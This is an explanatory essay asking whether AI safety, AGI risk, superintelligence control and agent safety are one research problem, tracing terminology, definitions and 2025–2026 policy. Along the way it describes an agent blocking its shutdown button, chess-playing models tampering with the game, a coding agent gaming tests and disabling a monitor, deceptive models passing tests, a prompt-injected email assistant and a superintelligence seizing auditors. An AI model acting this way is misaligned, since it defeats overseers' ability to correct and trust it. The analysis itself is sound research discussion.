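# Are AI Safety, AGI Risk, Superintelligence Control and Agent Safety One Research Problem?

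## What the four names mean and where they came from

AI safety is research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It includes alignment, which aims to make a system pursue what its developers or users intend or, more ambitiously, what is good for people. AGI risk is the study of catastrophes, up to human extinction, that might follow from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence control is the problem of keeping a system far more capable than any human from acting against human interests. Agent safety aims to prevent harm from AI systems that use tools to take many steps, in software or in the physical world, with little supervision.

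People who work under these four names disagree about whether they are working on the same problem, and the answer affects how to interpret their results. If there is one problem, an experiment on a coding assistant is also evidence about superintelligence, and a fix for the assistant is a start on controlling superintelligence. If there are several, the experiment and the fix may have no bearing on superintelligence.

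### An example of the work under each name

Much AI safety research consists of tests, many of them for reward hacking. A model hacks its reward when it scores well on a measure that developers use in training or testing without doing what they wanted to measure. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, told language models to win at chess against a stronger opponent. Some tried to tamper with the game, for example by modifying or deleting the opposing program. Winning fairly was very hard, so a recorded win would have been a reason to suspect cheating.

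Work on AGI risk often takes the form of a forecast. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the case for catastrophe into a series of premises, including that people will be able to build powerful planning systems, that they will have strong incentives to do so, and that such systems will be hard to align. He estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplied these to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, treats his evaluation as the most rigorous to date. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to above 10%. Doubling any one of the probabilities doubles the result, so two careful people who disagree about a single premise can reach very different estimates.

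The classic example in superintelligence control is an argument about a shutdown button. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, present it in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument concerns an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score under a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. The agent should score outcomes by U1, "follow the user's instructions", until someone presses the button, and by U2, "shut down with few side effects", afterward. But while U1 is in force, a press lowers the expected U1 score, so the agent does best by keeping people away from the button or deleting the code behind it.

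The obvious repair is to fold both rules into a single function:

V = U1 if nobody has pressed the button; V = U2 if somebody has.

The agent now has no reason to delete the code, since the switch is part of what V rewards, but it still has a reason to meddle with the button. Suppose it expects 10 points from carrying on and 4 from shutting down. It then gains by blocking the press. If the numbers were reversed, it would gain by causing a press, say by frightening the user. A programmer might rescale U2 so that both options are worth 10, but this works only until the agent's expectations change. If the job goes badly and the expected U1 score drops to 6, shutdown becomes the better option. According to Burden et al., an agent that is indifferent to shutdown therefore has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. MIRI ran workshops on this problem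 with several mathematicians, and Yudkowsky and Soares report that nobody came up with a really good idea.

How much this matters for real systems is disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that real AIs do not come with a utility function that programmers can open and edit. They compare the puzzle to a physics exercise about a perfectly smooth inclined plane, which a student should be able to solve before trying anything harder. One commenter on *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, a forum post of the same material, replies that these problems "basically don't matter" for the behaviour of today's language-model agents. More recently, *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a solution that converts nearly any goal into one that accepts correction, reportedly without loss of performance.

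Agent safety deals with more everyday problems, such as prompt injection, in which someone places text in what an agent reads and the agent obeys it as if its user had written it. For example, a stranger sends an email that says to forward the last ten invoices, and the assistant that sorts the recipient's email forwards them. One defence is to mark everything that arrives from outside as data and train the model to take orders only from unmarked text. The assistant in this example fails because it mistakes a stranger's words for its user's, not because it has a goal that conflicts with the user's.

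### From control to alignment

The worry about controlling AI is older than any of the four names. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines than people can, and those machines would design still better ones, in what he called an intelligence explosion. As Burden et al. recount, Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the institute that later became MIRI and called its goal Friendly AI, meaning a system whose actions are on the whole good for humanity.

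In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, used the phrase "the control problem" instead. He divided solutions into those that limit what a system can do and those that shape what it aims at. He also introduced the term "instrumental convergence" for the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* takes its definition from his book, that some subgoals are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The button puzzle is a special case because pressing the button interferes with almost any goal, so it hardly matters what U1 is. The feared outcome is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

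It is not entirely clear who introduced the word "alignment" in 2014. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the term "AI alignment problem" to "Corrigibility", a paper they wrote with Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. But MIRI's *New paper* (2014), the announcement of 18 October, still calls the field "Friendly AI research", and the word "alignment" appears neither there nor in the abstract. "Corrigibility" calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, and it presents the shutdown problem as wide open.

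A MIRI insider gives a different account in the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*, recalling that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggested the term to MIRI in 2014. Drafts of the institute's research agenda used "Friendly AI" on 23 October and "aligned AI" by 20 November. Between those dates, on 14 November, Russell (2014) warned in *Of myths and moonshine* that a machine's utility function "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded at Oxford, quoted this line. But when another participant in the thread asked Russell in person, he said he had not coined the term.

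Perhaps MIRI revised the paper before it appeared at a workshop in January 2015, in which case more than one of these stories could be true. Whoever deserves the credit, the drafts show that the group renamed its subject within about a month while keeping the same research agenda, so a new name in this field is weak evidence of a new problem.

The choice of word did reflect opinions about remedies, though. The same MIRI insider explains that the institute dropped "value" from "value alignment" so that people wouldn't think the whole task was learning human values. Yudkowsky and Soares dislike "AI control" because it suggests building a machine with bad goals and then forcing it to behave. A researcher who writes as davidad traced the later use of "alignment" in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*. Paul Christiano, an influential alignment researcher, still preferred "AI control"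 in 2016 and renamed his blog at some point in the next two years. "Alignment" became popular in 2018 with Rohin Shah's newsletter and the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion. Russell meanwhile moved away from the term, and by 2019 he was writing about "the problem of control".

### How "safety" became wider and then split

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy was already using the term "AI safety engineering" in 2011. The best-known account of how the word "safety" spread is David Krueger's *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*. Krueger is a long-standing member of the community that worries about extinction, and he was a founding research director at the UK government's AI Safety Institute. In his view, that community adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make its concern respectable, widening the subject to include problems like stopping self-driving cars from crashing.

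Krueger's example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and three colleagues published in 2016. They explained five problems with the help of an imaginary cleaning robot:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up.
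- **Scalable oversight.** Its owner cannot check every decision, such as whether a stray object is rubbish or someone's phone.
- **Safe exploration.** It should try out new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop into a power socket.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits from one kind of building turn out to be dangerous in another.

None of this requires a superintelligence, and the robot could be an ordinary engineering project. The meaning of "scalable oversight" has since shifted. In 2016 the difficulty was mostly that people could not give feedback on everything. Now the term covers methods for supervising systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully judge. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a forum post, gives the reason: current techniques rely on human supervision, and people will not be able to supervise superhuman models reliably.

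Krueger is one participant describing other people's motives, and he cites no document setting out the plan. Another explanation fits the 2016 paper about as well. The paper may reflect a belief that a clumsy robot and a superintelligence would fail for the same reasons, and a decision to start with the case that could be studied. Russell made a similar claim in a set of slides, writing that value alignment is needed "even for subintelligent systems in human environments". If that is right, the widening was good science, regardless of its effect on the field's reputation.

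People came to use the term "AI safety" loosely. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend the broadest definition, which includes any research that aims to reduce harm from AI. People whose main concern was extinction wanted a narrower term, and Krueger reports that "AI existential safety" became popular as a way to resist this broadening. He mentions a fellow research director at the UK institute, Yarin Gal, who called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety one. Krueger himself helped spread the term. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, he and Andrew Critch released their ARCHES paper in 2020, and the "ES" in its title stands for "existential safety". Burden et al. use the term to mean preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally grave as human extinction.

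The meaning of "alignment" also loosened, for a commercial reason. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could translate and summarise, but it did not follow instructions, so users had to know how to write text whose likely continuation was the answer. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger describes how alignment techniques turned such a model into a product that anyone could use, and how researchers then began to say "alignment" when they meant getting language models to do what we want. He distinguishes intent alignment, where the system behaves as intended, from value alignment, where it acts according to someone's values, and lists confusing the two as one of several mix-ups over the word. A translation app needs only intent alignment, but someone about to give an AI system lasting power over their affairs would want value alignment as well.

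The terms "alignment" and "safety" have more or less swapped connotations. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger called "alignment" the term more specific to existential risk. More recently, a researcher told him that they "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff".

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, but the concern about such systems is still current. Krueger points out that companies plan to have AI systems build their successors, so a superintelligence might work differently from today's models and need completely different techniques.

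Agent safety came last of the four, and its vocabulary, such as "attackers" and "permissions", comes from computer security much more than from Bostrom's book. The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which a website runs a visitor's input as a database command. At the time, the main risk was that an injected line would make a chatbot write something embarrassing. After OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to outside services in March 2023, a line hidden in a web page could lead to a purchase or a leaked file.

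### Four meanings of "one research problem"

Two people can agree on all of this history and still argue past each other, because "one research problem" has at least four meanings.

The weakest claim is that the fields share an aim. If the aim is vague enough, this is almost trivially true, since everyone mentioned so far wants AI systems not to hurt people. The evidence for a shared aim is the goals people state in definitions and research agendas, and their survey answers about what they hope to prevent.

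The fields share a cause if the failures in each come from the same source. Russell's remark about subintelligent systems points towards a shared cause, but the Corrigibility paper opens with a reason for caution. In the copy at Longterm Wiki's *Corrigibility Research*, Soares and colleagues observe that engineers can stop a present-day system and modify it as they like, whereas a system beyond human intelligence might be able to interfere with attempts to "pull the plug". The same incentive could exist in both systems but do damage only in the second.

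Evidence about a shared cause can come from theoretical arguments and from experiments in which researchers introduce a suspected cause and observe the effects. One example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly more broadly. If a model learns to write insecure code and then gives malicious advice about something unrelated, this suggests that the two behaviours have a common cause, because nobody taught them together. Incidents can also help if investigators can reconstruct why a system did what it did. Correlations across models are harder to interpret. If the models that do well on one safety test also do well on others, the reason could be a common cause or just that some models are more capable than others.

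The fields have a shared remedy if a fix found in one works in another. With the email assistant and the agent with the button, researchers want the same thing, a system that stays answerable to the people in charge of it, but the fix for one does not work for the other. Marking outside text as data helps the email assistant, whose only error was about who was giving the orders. It does not help with the button, because that agent has correctly identified who wants to press it and blocks them because it loses points if they do. Solving the button puzzle would not protect the email assistant either, because a perfectly corrigible assistant would accept every correction that came through the proper channel, and so would obey an attacker who managed to forge that channel.

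Other remedies work in more settings. An assistant without permission to send mail cannot leak the invoices, whatever led it to try, and the same restriction also stops a system with bad goals until it is capable enough to get around it. So two fields can share a remedy even when their problems have different causes. But a remedy may fail in a second field even when the cause is the same. A human rater can mark down a chatbot for a cheat that the rater notices, but the same kind of cheat by a superhuman system might look like excellent work. Neither a common theory nor correlated test scores can therefore establish that two fields share a remedy, so someone has to test the remedy from one field in the other.

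Finally, the fields may share a community, meaning that their researchers cite one another, write papers together and regard one another as colleagues. Publication records, surveys, interviews and fieldwork all provide direct evidence on this. In davidad's reconstruction, pretty much every contemporary use of "AI alignment" goes back at least partly to MIRI, including the uses at OpenAI and DeepMind. This is good evidence that the term spread through connected people, but poor evidence about mechanisms, because a close-knit group can use one name for two different problems, and groups that never read each other can be stuck on the same problem.

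## How researchers, companies and governments define the field

Of the four ways these fields could be one research problem, a shared aim is the easiest to check, because researchers, companies and governments all write down their aims. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) makes the most careful attempt to unite the fields by aim. It defends a broad definition, the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems.

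That definition covers the cleaning robot, the shutdown button and the email assistant, along with work on biased algorithms, misinformation and privacy. It is broad, but it excludes some work. For example, a researcher might build a tool that tells someone denied a loan by a bank's model which facts would have changed the decision. If the purpose is to let the applicant understand and contest the decision, the tool serves transparency or justice, not AI safety. Work on how AI could make new forms of political representation possible is also excluded, because it aims to produce a benefit.

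### What people profess and what they apply

Harding and Kirk-Giannini borrow a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. A group's manifest concept is the one its members think they are using, and its operative concept is the one they use in practice to sort cases. A manager may sincerely believe that she hires on merit while in fact hiring people from her old university. On this account, many AI safety researchers would similarly give something like the Safety Conception if asked for a definition, but they often treat research on bias or privacy as marginal to safety or as a different subject.

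Some people reserve the term "AI safety" for preventing catastrophes from future systems, which conflicts with the broad definition. The two philosophers call this the Catastrophic Conception and find it in some prominent sources. Wikipedia's article on AI safety first defines the field as covering accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks. In a 2021 paper, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize "long-term and long-tail risks" in their definition of machine-learning safety. Sam Bowman, in a 2022 guide to the field, uses "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably, but grants that "AI safety" is vague enough to allow other readings.

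Another common approach is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates how likely they are and recommends ways to reduce the risk. The Safety Conception already includes the aim of reducing harm, so this "Engineering Conception" adds something only if it means that safety engineering has distinctive methods and that work counts as AI safety to the extent that it applies them. Tests of how a model handles unfamiliar inputs would then qualify, but Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence and a proposal to license models according to the computing power used to train them would not.

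The two philosophers' argument needs more evidence about the operative concept, meaning the one people apply in practice. Most of their evidence comes from definitions, mission statements and introductions, which show what people profess. The main exception is a 2024 study of the AI safety community by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who describe its members as generally interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events. Data on which papers safety workshops reject and which applicants safety funders turn down would help show which concept people apply. The two philosophers have shown that the professed definitions contradict one another, but they have only made it plausible that practice is narrower than the broadest definition.

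### The case for the broad definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini are doing what philosophers call conceptual engineering, which means asking what concept it would be best to have. They do not claim that the Safety Conception describes current usage. They want a concept of AI safety that explains why the standard research programmes belong to one field and helps to reduce harm from AI.

On explanation, they start from the fact that the field includes both philosophers who ask whether agents in general have reasons to seek power and engineers who build detectors for abnormal inputs. These two groups share no methods and hardly any subject matter. On the Safety Conception, they are connected by the aim of preventing harm from AI.

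They argue that the Catastrophic Conception explains this badly, because most technical work uses existing models and has no special connection to large harms. A method for making a model robust to hostile inputs works the same way whether the input would lead to an insult or an epidemic. They also point out that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training text. In their view, some feared catastrophes, such as AI permanently undermining democracy, are larger versions of harms that social researchers already study.

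They compare how well three imaginary research communities would reduce harm. The first ranks projects purely by how much harm each would prevent, and consults whoever knows most about preventing it. The second considers only projects that address catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. The first community should prevent the most harm, because the other two reject good projects for reasons unrelated to their merit.

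They argue that researchers on social harms and researchers on catastrophes should publish in the same venues, and that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They also want people who study deceptive AI to read the work on misinformation, and people who study toxic language to follow research on what happens inside a model.

### Does a shared aim make a field?

The argument from the three communities is true almost by construction. A community that ranks all projects perfectly by harm prevented will prevent more harm than one that ranks only a smaller set perfectly. But a definition only settles who belongs to the field. It doesn't help a funding committee weigh an unfair hiring decision against a small probability of extinction. In response to the fear that catastrophic risks would lose out, the paper says that work on them would lose only its automatic priority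 and would still come first if it had the most merit. The paper also states a suspicion that it does not. Much of the disagreement with people who work on AGI risk is about that suspicion, which the definition cannot settle.

Another of their arguments also counts against their own view, the Safety Conception. They note that two papers could report similar experiments on a current model while only one claims to help with future catastrophes. The Catastrophic Conception would count only that paper as AI safety, though both make the same research contribution, and they reasonably call this gatekeeping. The Safety Conception has the same problem. If two papers report the same method for making image classifiers robust, but one author wants to prevent car crashes and the other wants a higher benchmark score, it counts only the first as AI safety. Any definition by aim will separate identical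 work in this way, because people can do the same research for different reasons.

Their definition of a field is also in tension with one of their main conclusions. In a footnote, they define a field as any recognisably cohesive community of researchers who inquire into a subject. But they conclude that people working on social harms and people working on catastrophes should be better integrated, which suggests that the two groups don't yet form a cohesive community. By their own definition, then, the broad field is something they would like to create.

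A shared aim gives people a reason to compare their projects and talk to each other, but it does not make one group's results evidence about another group's problem. In road safety, for example, engineers who design brakes, lawyers who draft drink-driving laws and doctors who treat head injuries all want fewer people to die on the roads. It makes sense for a transport ministry to fund them from one budget and compare how many deaths each prevents, but a discovery about brake pads may tell doctors nothing about head injuries.

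Results carry over from one problem to another only if the problems are connected in some further way. Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer one such connection when they claim that a model's hate speech and bomb instructions have a shared cause. This is plausible for harms that consist of a model repeating what it read, but it doesn't cover an agent that blocks its own shutdown, which could happen without any text about shutdown in the training data.

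They also say that an experiment on a current model can be presented as protection against a later one only by assuming that the two are similar enough for the lesson to carry over. How plausible that assumption is, they say, will vary from case to case. Research on scalable oversight is an example. One way to test a method for supervising a superhuman system is "sandwiching", in which researchers choose a task where a model is better than its supervisor but worse than an expert. The supervisor tries to get good work out of the model, and the expert then checks the result. Researchers hope that a method that passes will also work where no expert exists, but nobody can check that in advance.

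### A narrower problem: loss of control

Another approach is to define a problem rather than a field, narrowly enough to say what a solution would be. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith does this with superintelligence in mind.

He starts from two goals. "Safety" means avoiding a loss of control, and "Benefits" means getting access to the main good things a superintelligence could do. But pursuing Benefits can lead to a loss of control.

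Carlsmith says an AI has "gone rogue" if it seeks power in problematic ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. Examples include resisting shutdown, lying about its abilities, escaping from the environment where it runs and gathering resources without permission. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which AIs go rogue on such a scale, and efforts to correct them fail so badly, that they become the dominant actors on the planet. Failing to stop one system is not enough to meet this definition. Many AIs with different goals could go rogue without coordinating and still end up with all the power between them. Voluntarily handing power to AIs does not by itself count as loss of control, although it makes any later rogue behaviour more dangerous.

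A society can escape failure in several ways. It *avoids* the problem if it does not build superintelligent agents, which is the current situation. It *handles* the problem if it builds them and keeps control but cannot safely use their main abilities, perhaps because it uses them only for mathematics in a sealed facility. It *solves* the problem if it builds them, keeps control, gets the benefits and can safely use their main abilities.

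A solution in this sense doesn't guarantee that a still more capable system would be safe, or that a careful developer could keep pace with a reckless one. Catastrophe could still follow soon afterwards, for instance because someone else's rogue system is already loose. Carlsmith accepts these limits because his main hope is to get safe, superintelligent help with whatever comes next.

Carlsmith's definition of the alignment problem leaves out some large-scale harms that the Safety Conception covers. Suppose a dictatorship builds a superintelligence that obeys it perfectly and uses it to crush all opposition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count research to prevent this as AI safety. Under Carlsmith's definition, the dictatorship may have solved the alignment problem, since the AI didn't go rogue and the regime could have used it to cure diseases if it had wanted to. Carlsmith still cares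 about that outcome, but he uses "alignment problem" for only one way things could go wrong and leaves the others to be described by other terms.

### Accidents and attackers

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, computer scientists Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) divide the field by whether someone is trying to cause harm. They define safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and security as its resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

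They explain why this matters with an example from communications. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line, along with a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob recomputes the checksum to see whether noise has changed anything. This works well against noise but is useless against Eve, who intercepts the message, changes it and computes a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice and Bob need a code that depends on a secret key only they share. In both cases the harm is a corrupted message and the aim is to detect it, but the remedy for noise fails against an opponent who knows how it works.

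This definition, unlike the Safety Conception, is about causes and remedies. Lin and colleagues class biased outputs, unfamiliar conditions, misaligned goals and even existential risk as safety problems, and prompt injection, poisoned training data and stolen models as security problems. They stress that safety and security affect each other. An attacker who takes over a self-driving car (a security failure) can cause a crash (a safety failure), and an emergency shutdown mechanism is of little use if an intruder can disable it.

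A model that deceives its overseers is hard to classify. There may be no human attacker, so by this definition the problem belongs to safety, where Lin and colleagues place power-seeking. But such a model would resemble Eve more than it resembles noise, because if it knows how a test works, it can produce whatever answer passes. The problem would have started as an accident, but the developers would have to treat it as an attack. Lin and colleagues' distinction is clear when only people have intentions, but less clear for the systems that people who work on superintelligence control worry about.

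### Six projects under five definitions

The table below applies these definitions to six projects. Some entries are judgments the researchers, companies or governments made themselves, and others follow from the wording of their definitions.

| Project | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception | Loss of control (Carlsmith) | Safety or security (Lin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
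| Bias audit of a hiring model | In | Out | In | Out | Safety |
| Prompt-injection defence | In | Out | In | Out, with one exception | Security |
| Interpretability of deception | In | In | In, as a search for hazards | In | Safety |
| Theorem about shutdown | In | In | Out | In | Safety |
| Bioweapons misuse test | In | In | In | Out | Security, on a loose reading |
| Monitoring a coding agent | In | Only as practice for later systems | In | In, if the monitor looks for rogue behaviour | Both |

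Only the interpretability project, which looks inside a model for signs that it is lying, clearly fits every definition. The Safety Conception covers all six projects, and each of the narrower definitions covers a different set.

The bioweapons test, which checks whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, is the hardest to place. The potential harm is catastrophic, but the test falls outside Carlsmith's problem because a model that helps a terrorist is doing what its user wants. It also fits neither of Lin and colleagues' formal definitions. Their definition of safety excludes intended harm, and their definition of security requires an attack on the model's data, algorithms or operations, which a terrorist who only asks a question hasn't made. Elsewhere, though, they list deliberate misuse under security and say that it often lies where safety and security overlap.

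The exception for prompt injection comes from the wording of "gone rogue". An email assistant that forwards some invoices because of injected text is not seeking power. But if the text tells an agent to copy itself to another server and gather computing resources, the agent is seeking power in a way that neither its user nor its designer intended, so it literally meets the definition even though an outsider instructed it. Defences against prompt injection would therefore help a little to prevent loss of control, and would help more as agents became more capable.

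The purpose of monitoring the coding agent depends on what the monitor looks for. Flagging deleted files serves ordinary reliability, flagging instructions hidden in a downloaded package serves security, and flagging attempts to switch off the monitor serves Carlsmith's purpose. A company would probably build all of these into one program, so the same team can work under three of the four names. This helps explain why people find the names interchangeable in practice even when the definitions differ.

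### The lines in official documents

Official documents sort risks mainly for practical purposes, such as deciding what a company must test. They are still informative, because institutions that hire staff or enforce rules need more precise categories than researchers do.

The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the broadest of these definitions. Lin and colleagues, who advise against defining "safety" this broadly, note that the January 2025 edition extended the term to preventing criminals and others from using AI for harm. The 2026 edition keeps that breadth and sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It places loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability, while biological weapons fall under malicious use and effects on jobs under systemic risks. But its scope is narrower in another way, as it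 concentrates on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities and no longer has a separate section on bias.

The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities by an international group of scientists, sorts work by what researchers do. They can assess a system's risks, build a trustworthy system, or monitor and control it once it is running. A bias audit and a bioweapons test would both count as risk assessment, though they have little else in common. This suits a list of priorities meant for many governments to accept, because people can agree that assessment is worth funding even if they disagree about which risks matter most.

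The safety and security chapter of the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models applies to developers of the most capable models. It lists four risks they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A single system that stops following its operators' instructions would qualify. A company could therefore report a loss of control to EU regulators that would not meet Carlsmith's definition, which requires rogue AIs to dominate the planet.

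Companies' frameworks are close to the Catastrophic Conception. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It covered only severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Few hiring models could cause harm on that scale. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 treats misuse by people and misalignment of the model as separate kinds of risk, much as Lin and colleagues would. Both companies also work on bias and privacy, but under separate policies, a division that Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to end.

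Governments have moved from "safety" to "security". In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The new name therefore reflected a narrower scope. But it did not follow the distinction between safety and security that Lin and colleagues recommend, because the institute kept working on alignment, which is safety by their definition.

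The American counterpart also dropped the word "safety" from its name in 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In January 2026 the center asked for public comment on how to secure AI agents, and a month later it announced an initiative on agent standards. Its request for comment covers attacks such as hidden instructions and poisoned models. It also covers agents that nobody has tampered with but that cause harm by gaming their instructions or pursuing the wrong goals. These problems, known as reward hacking and misalignment, are two of the oldest subjects in AI safety. The center evidently thought that anyone protecting a computer system needs to consider them as well as attacks.

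An executive order of June 2026 continued in the same direction. In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House presents the order as a way to strengthen American cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure, and gives priority to defending military and civilian government networks.

### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

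On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As the law firm's summary in Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains, it sets out four layers of controls and audits:

- **Internal controls.** Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
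- **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This person or firm independently assesses whether the controls work.
- **A committee of the board.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone else and make sure that the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary. The Axios reporter Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories do say that every company that trains and deploys frontier models should adopt the four layers, and that it may make sense to write them into law over time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord has no common auditor appointed by the government and no single method of testing, two large gaps that leave the companies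 to work out standards among themselves.

The accord clearly covers two of the six projects in the table, the bioweapons test and the monitoring of a coding agent, but its stated concerns do not include the subject of the bias audit. Its first layer lists misuse, alignment and agents that break into other systems together, without suggesting that they might need different treatment. None of the layers is specific to machines more capable than people. An auditor judging whether such a machine "behaves as intended" would face the whole problem of scalable oversight, for which the accord offers no method.

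An order that Trump signed the same day helps explain the title. The text, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" wherever the law permits. For now, the new term has the same meaning that artificial intelligence already has in US law. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, that is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people define, which would include a program that recommends films. In federal documents, "Super Intelligence safety" therefore means AI safety in its broadest sense. Bostrom and Carlsmith use "superintelligence" for a kind of system that would need its own safety research.

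The wording may change again, because the order gave the president's science adviser until 28 November to propose a legal definition that reflects the abilities of current frontier systems. Arnold & Porter note that only Congress can change the statute and that the order does not say whether the proposal will be public. A narrower definition could take some products out of laws that now cover AI, so this name could eventually have legal consequences that the others lack. Later in the year, Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon require the term. *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details, and that a binding rule would probably need formal rulemaking and could prompt a lawsuit over compelled speech.

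Not all other governments have followed. When Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to hold talks on AI, the American side called them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua referred to an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" in a report carried by Beijing Review as *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the talks as a dialogue "on SI". According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he said that each government would be able to warn the other quickly about serious AI incidents, and that he expected the two to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

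## Theoretical arguments for one shared cause and for a break at superhuman ability

Even if everyone adopted a single definition of AI safety, the failures it covered could still have unrelated causes. The case for a shared cause is theoretical. It tries to derive the same problem for a chatbot, a coding agent and a superintelligence from how people build AI systems. Some critics accept this argument for today's systems but think lessons from those systems stop applying at superhuman ability. Others think agents fail for reasons the argument leaves out.

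### From an imperfect measure to resisting correction

The derivation has three steps:

1. Designers cannot write down everything they want, so they train a system on something they can measure, such as ratings, test results or profit.
2. The harder the system optimises the measure, the further the measure drifts from what the designers wanted. This is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.
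3. A system that plans ahead will do better on almost any measure if it keeps its options open and stops people from correcting it. This is instrumental convergence.

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on users' ratings. Users like correct answers, but they also like being told they are right. A little training mostly removes errors and rudeness, so the ratings and the answers improve together. When the simple improvements run out, flattery is the easiest way to raise ratings further, and the ratings keep rising while the answers get worse. The third step hardly applies here. A confident tone does make errors harder to notice and mark down, but training rewards that tone whether or not the chatbot plans it.

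A coding agent earns points when its program passes a set of tests. It can write a good program, or it can write one that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Unlike the chatbot, which would gain nothing by staying on after its last reply, the agent may also earn points from later tasks if it keeps running. If it expects to finish 50 more tasks at one point each, and a monitor will halt it for tampering with the tests, disabling the monitor is worth up to 50 points.

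Suppose a superintelligence has to maximise a company's reported profit. It could design better products, but it could also take control of the accounts, the auditors and eventually anyone with the authority to replace it. It has the same incentive as the coding agent, but a longer future to protect and far better means of protecting it.

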